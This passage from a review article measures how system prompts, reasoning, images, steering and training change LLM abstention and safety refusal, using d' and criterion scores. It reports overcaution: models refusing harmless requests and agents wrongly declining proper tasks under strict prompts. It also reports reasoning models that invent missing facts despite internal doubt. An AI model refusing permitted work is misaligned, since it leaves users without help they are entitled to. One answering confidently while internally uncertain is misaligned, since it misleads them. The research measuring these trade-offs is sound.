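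The study also compared two versions of the checking prompt, which differed only in an opening sentence that framed the task as an audit. For Qwen-7B, this made almost no difference on either set of questions. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, the results were:

| Score for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA | ROC area | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.611 | 52.8% | 49.1% |
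| Self-check, default wording | 0.548 | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Self-check, audit wording | 0.620 | 50.8% | 46.2% |

The answers are the same in all three rows, so the two wordings produced different frontiers for the same kind of score. The study doesn't test whether the difference exceeds chance. If it does, the wording shifted one score's frontier and not the best obtainable curve, because a prompt that comes after the answer can't change what the model represented when it answered.

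Wording may matter less for a stronger model and simpler questions. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to state its confidence on PopQA, using four paraphrases of the request, and also tried scales such as 0 to 20 and 0 to 100. Accuracy stayed at 37 to 38%, and the average squared error of the stated confidences varied only from 0.33 to 0.36. But this error depends on both calibration and ranking, so changes in ranking could go undetected if changes in calibration offset them.

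### System prompts and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a system prompt that described when a model should not give a definite answer. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined to give a definite answer, and precision, the share of declined questions that were in fact unanswerable. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly lowering precision.

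If precision really stayed the same, this is weak evidence that the models became better at spotting unanswerable questions. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable and a model has 40% recall and 90% precision, so it declines about 4% of the answerable questions. If recall rose to 60% only because the model became more cautious, then under the equal-variance model it would decline about 12% of the answerable questions, and precision would fall to 84%. Keeping precision at 90% would require d' to rise from about 1.4 to 1.8.

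Such an improvement is plausible because the prompt lists what to look for, such as false premises and missing context. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kirichenko and colleagues did not plot risk-coverage curves for the two prompts. The language model that classified the replies also matched human labels only 88% of the time, and the result covers only unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt gives models the ability to reason about uncertainty.

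### Reasoning before answering

Kirichenko and colleagues found that recall fell in two models trained to reason at length, even though reasoning gives a model the chance to notice that a fact is missing. They compared a DeepSeek R1 version of Llama 70B and s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The average drop was 24%, and recall fell even on mathematics and science questions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

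More reasoning at the time of answering had a similar effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit for s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy on answerable questions improved, but recall fell on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and did not improve on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

The models had often detected the difficulty, since their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. When the grader also read the reasoning, it counted more abstentions, but precision fell, especially for s1.1, which is trained in a way that encourages it to write "Wait" and question its own reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to state it.

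These findings suggest that the models' decisions are worse than their information allows. The models' training is a likely reason. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced recall in a separate set of models released at successive stages of training. This training rewards correct solutions, so a model may learn to always offer a solution. But lower recall could mean only that the models became more likely to answer, and higher accuracy could improve the frontier at the same time.

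To tell these apart, researchers have to compare risk at matched coverage, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for any two methods of abstaining. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, comparing a version that reasons before answering with one that answers directly. At 62.7% coverage, the reasoning version got 6.2% of its answers wrong and the direct version 3.3%. The direct version was more accurate at every coverage tested, though its lead narrowed from 16 points at full coverage to about 3 points at 40%.

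The two versions needed different confidence scores. For the direct version, the score was the entropy of the answer. For the reasoning version, answer entropy predicted errors no better than chance (area under the ROC curve 0.492), so the score came from the reasoning text instead. An experimenter who used answer entropy for both would have concluded that reasoning destroys the information needed to detect the model's errors, when much of it remained in the reasoning text.

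Some of the gap may come from missing answers. Withholding the least certain 20% of the reasoning version's answers left 62.7% coverage, and withholding 30% left 54.9%, which implies that it had answered only about 78% of the questions. If its 71.0% accuracy at full coverage counts the unanswered 22% as errors, about 91% of the answers it gave were right. The two versions also have different weights, so the difference between their frontiers can't be attributed to reasoning at the time of answering. Using a prompt to switch reasoning on and off in a single model would test whether reasoning causes the difference.

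## Whether system prompts improve the choice of which requests to refuse

A model that refuses more requests will usually fulfil fewer unsafe ones, just as a model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors. Developers often add a safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harm. According to *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), this prompt could help the model recognise harmful requests, or it could only make refusal more likely. A model that has become better at recognising harm will refuse a request about disposing of evidence after a crime more often, without also refusing a request about disposing of recyclable materials more often.

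### Coverage and risk for requests

For safety refusals, coverage becomes the share of requests that the model fulfils, and risk becomes the share of fulfilled requests that were unsafe. Let u be the share of unsafe requests in the test. The hit rate h is now the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

coverage = u(1 − h) + (1 − u)(1 − f)

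risk = u(1 − h) / coverage

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones.

| Unsafe requests in the test | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 0.1% |

The model behaves identically in all three rows, but its risk differs by a factor of almost 90 because the mix of safe and unsafe requests differs. With factual questions, the corresponding quantity is the model's accuracy, which a prompt can change. Here, whoever assembles the test chooses the mix, so risk measured on mostly unsafe requests is a poor guide to risk in ordinary use.

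The ROC curve is more reliable because h depends only on the unsafe requests and f only on the safe ones. Sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) are calculated from these two rates. Since the response is now a refusal, a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Sensitivity still depends on how hard it is to tell the safe requests from the unsafe ones, so system prompts need to be compared on the same requests.

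### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran such a comparison on 13 models. Their eight kinds of system prompt told the model to put one thing first:

- answering directly;
- refusing unsafe requests;
- clarifying unclear ones;
- relying on sufficient evidence;
- following higher-priority instructions;
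- treating quoted or retrieved text as untrusted;
- giving safe, limited help;
- treating harmful text as material to analyse.

Each kind of prompt came in three levels of clarity. A vague "refuse" prompt told the model to put safety first, an explicit one named the types of request to refuse, and the third level added instructions for doubtful cases. With three wordings of each, there were 72 prompts.

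Ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests under every system prompt. The requests included 400 harmful ones from HarmBench and 450 from XSTest, which combines 250 safe requests that sound dangerous with 200 unsafe ones. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost.

Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' and c for every combination of model, kind of prompt and clarity, 312 in all. They then measured how much each factor mattered with partial η²:

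partial η² = variation the factor explains / (variation the factor explains + variation no factor explains)

Variation here is the sum of squared differences from the average. The denominator excludes variation explained by the other factors, so the values can add up to more than 1. The last two columns below divide by the total variation instead. They can be calculated from the published test statistics because every model received every kind of prompt at every level of clarity.

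| Factor | Partial η² for sensitivity | Partial η² for criterion | Share of all variation in sensitivity | Share of all variation in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Kind of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The choice of model affects both measures far more than the prompt does. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also suggests that models don't share one frontier. Across models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with the rate of producing unsafe content (r = −0.032). On one set of requests, Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%) than Airavata-7B (40.7% and 11.7%).

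Within a model, the kind of prompt mostly changed the criterion, c. All 13 models refused more readily under "refuse" prompts (average c of 0.302) than under "answer" prompts (0.553). For a model with the average d' of about 2.37, lowering c by this much would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

System prompts had a small effect on sensitivity (d'), which averaged 2.46 under "answer" prompts, 2.28 under "clarify" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. The differences between "answer" prompts and each of the other two are unlikely to be due to chance. If half the requests are unsafe and the model fulfils half of all requests under either prompt, the increase in d' from "evidence" to "answer" prompts would lower risk from 13.0% to 10.9%.

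Individual models may respond more strongly than these averages suggest. In the statistical model, a prompt has the same effect on every model, so any differences in that effect count as unexplained variation. Unexplained variation makes up 8.5% of the total variation in sensitivity, more than ten times the share explained by the kind of prompt. Some of it is noise, but Gupta and Tanwisuth also report that the direction of the differences in d' varied between models.

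Models refused more with clearer prompts. The criterion c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those that covered doubtful cases, while d' barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The vague "answer", "clarify" and "evidence" prompts don't mention refusing, but six of their nine longest versions do. The models may therefore have refused more because more of the prompts mentioned refusing, rather than because the prompts were clearer.

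### Responses that are neither refusal nor compliance

A refuse-or-comply score doesn't capture much of what the prompts changed. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds. The responses include those to another 2,520 items that test how models handle conflicting instructions. The table shows how often each kind appeared under the prompts meant to encourage it and under all other prompts.

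| Response | Under other prompts | Under the matching prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refuses | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Asks for clarification | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Gives safe, limited help | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Upholds higher-priority instructions | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Treats outside text as data | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The calculation of d' counts every response except a plain refusal as not refusing. If someone asks for help with a crime, a model that asks what they mean, or declines and suggests something harmless, is scored as failing to refuse. This could explain why "clarify" prompts had one of the lowest values of d'. They may have led models to ask questions about unsafe requests they would otherwise have refused, without making the models worse at recognising harm.

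### How far to trust the result

The proprietary models' results are very imprecise because there were so few requests. The set that all 13 models shared had 20 safe requests and eight unsafe ones. Refusing seven of the unsafe requests instead of six raises d' by more than 0.4, about twice the largest average difference between kinds of prompt.

Filters outside the model can also block requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of one set of harmless requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Gupta and Tanwisuth left blocked requests with empty responses out of their scores, so their figures measure the models rather than the services people use.

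The kind of prompt had a larger effect on the criterion than on sensitivity, with or without the proprietary models. Without them, partial η² was 0.063 for sensitivity and 0.360 for the criterion. With all 13 models on the 28 shared requests, the values were 0.060 and 0.215.

All the safe requests came from XSTest, but two thirds of the unsafe ones came from HarmBench, so a model could separate them partly by style. The check on the 28 shared requests partly addresses this problem, because they all came from XSTest and gave the same pattern, but only eight of them were unsafe.

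The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of those tested. It was given only the responses, which hid which system prompt had produced each one but also what the user had asked. One person labelled 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the judge on 72. The two agreed on 18 of the 21 that the person labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person labelled as safe help. The judge labelled 15 of those 27 as compliance, which doesn't affect d', and 6 as refusals, which does.

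Unequal variances are less of a concern. If the line relating z(h) to z(f) had a slope of 0.8 instead of 1, the average shift in the criterion between "answer" and "refuse" prompts would change d' by about 0.06, which is too little to explain the gap of 0.21 between "answer" and "evidence" prompts.

Gupta and Tanwisuth drew their ROC curves from d' rather than by moving a threshold on a score, so nobody can check their shape. *RISA* (2026), a method that inspects a model's first response before choosing what to do, includes such a threshold. Raising it slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests but could weaken protection against harmful ones. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted their own refusals and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which could also serve as a score. Tracing a curve with either score under two system prompts would be a more direct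 test.

An independent experiment agrees with the averages. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt that tells a model to refuse dangerous requests supportively, with advice and sources of help, and to treat educational questions as normal. Compared with a prompt that only called the model a helpful assistant, it raised refusals of XSTest's unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of its safe ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the usual formulas, c fell from 0.44 to −0.04 and d' rose from 1.34 to 1.50. With 450 requests, chance could easily produce that rise in d'.

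Asking a model to reason first doesn't seem to help much either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added a cue to think step by step and found small, mixed changes in how often models complied with harmless requests that looked harmful. The content of the models' safety training made more difference.

### A blank image moves the refusal threshold

The criterion can move even when the added input contains no instruction. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests all came from OR-Bench, which avoids much of the problem of mixed sources.

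The picture clearly moved the criterion in 17 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. d' showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. These are five of the settings:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean version | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
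| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 22.9% → 3.0% | 90.7% → 71.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

Gemma and LLaVA moved almost exactly along one ROC curve. MiMo may have done the same, since a change of threshold alone would produce this rise in d' if the slope were about 0.7. Pixtral did not, because moving a threshold changes both refusal rates in the same direction, and Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests as before but about as many harmless ones. The picture therefore made Pixtral worse at choosing what to refuse.

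A photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank picture, but in most models neutral text of the same length did not. In 19 settings, the picture came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so the picture could not affect how they processed the request, yet the criterion still moved clearly in 14 of the 19. A model's readiness to refuse can evidently change without any change in how it processes the request. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the average change that the picture made to the activations at the last token of the input. Adding that change to the activations for requests without a picture raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests. The picture itself raised them to 81.

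### Agents that should decline to act

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that act through software tools can decide which tasks to carry out. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The model should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a contradictory instruction or a failed tool. Some of the reasons for declining concern harm and others missing information, so the test mixes safety refusal with abstention.

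Newer models aren't always better at distinguishing tasks they should complete from those they should decline. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d' rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more reluctant to decline. It completed more of the tasks it should have completed (86.9%, up from 82.2%) but correctly declined fewer of the others (43.0%, down from 52.5%). From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, d' rose from 1.49 to 2.06.

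Liu and colleagues also tested prompts directly by adding one of two clauses to three models' system prompts. The mild clause allowed the model to decline or ask a question if it couldn't complete the task correctly. The strong clause told it to check whether the request was clear, consistent and achievable, to take care with irreversible actions, and to stop if any check failed.

| Model | Clause | d' | c | Share of proper tasks wrongly declined |
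|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | 0.85 | 5.4% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 9.9% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | 0.24 | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | 0.40 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 1.73 | 0.01 | 18.8% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29.1% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | −0.65 | 40.7% |

For Claude Opus 4.7, both clauses changed only the criterion, and performance on complete pairs got worse because the model had not been too reluctant to decline without them. DeepSeek's results are the best evidence here that a prompt can improve the choice of which tasks to decline. Its criterion was almost the same under the two clauses, but under the strong one it wrongly declined fewer tasks and, by the published d' and c, correctly declined about 69% of the tasks it should have declined instead of 62%. Each clause was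 run once, and the intervals around each model's original d' are about ±0.25, so chance probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's improvement but could explain the smaller difference between Gemini's two clauses.

The strong clause may have worked because it told the models what to check. It was written with full knowledge of the eight reasons for declining and practically lists them. It also tells the agent to verify things before acting, which may lead to extra work. Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit prompts also gave criteria and did not raise d', but they dealt with single requests with nothing further to look up.

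### Steering and training

Dong and colleagues separated the two measures in another way, by changing the models instead of the prompts. Their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. Each situation has a number v for how far it is from normal, and each tool has a direction δ and a strength μ. The evidence in favour of the tool is

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

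A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry brings it to normal, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is yes. In a room three steps too wet, the same humidifier gives a ΔU of −2. The slope of a model's yes-rate against ΔU measures sensitivity, and the criterion is the value of ΔU at which the fitted rate crosses 50%. A positive criterion means the model is too reluctant to act.

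Dong and colleagues moved the criterion by steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues used the same method on Gemma's confidence. Dong's group then trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves (distillation), and separately trained the same four models on the correct answers.

| Model | Slope at first | Slope after distillation | Slope after training on answers | Criterion at first | Criterion after distillation | Criterion after training on answers |
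|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Distillation moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity, though this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. A further test ruled out differences larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma but was inconclusive for the other two models, and Mistral's slope fell by 0.17. Distillation raised accuracy by one to five percentage points. Training on the correct answers raised it by 17 to 24 points, and also raised sensitivity and brought the criterion close to zero.

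The change in criterion carried over to other tests of when to act, but the improvement in sensitivity didn't. Much of the change in criterion was a preference for the word "yes", although some of it appeared in two tests without yes-or-no answers.

FLIPACT doesn't involve unsafe requests, but steering has similar effects on safety refusals. In *OPIUM* (2026), steering Qwen2.5-7B with a standard refusal direction cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. A direction optimised both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones lowered harmful compliance only to 27.5%, but raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%. Both rates were better than the unsteered model's, which could not happen by moving along a single curve.

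Training for safety doesn't always bring such an improvement. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the more helpful its trained agents were, the less safe they tended to be (linear fit, R² = 0.77), even when the training rewarded both. But in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained models so that they could give the safe part of an answer instead of only refusing or complying. Their responses became more helpful, and safety stayed the same or improved.
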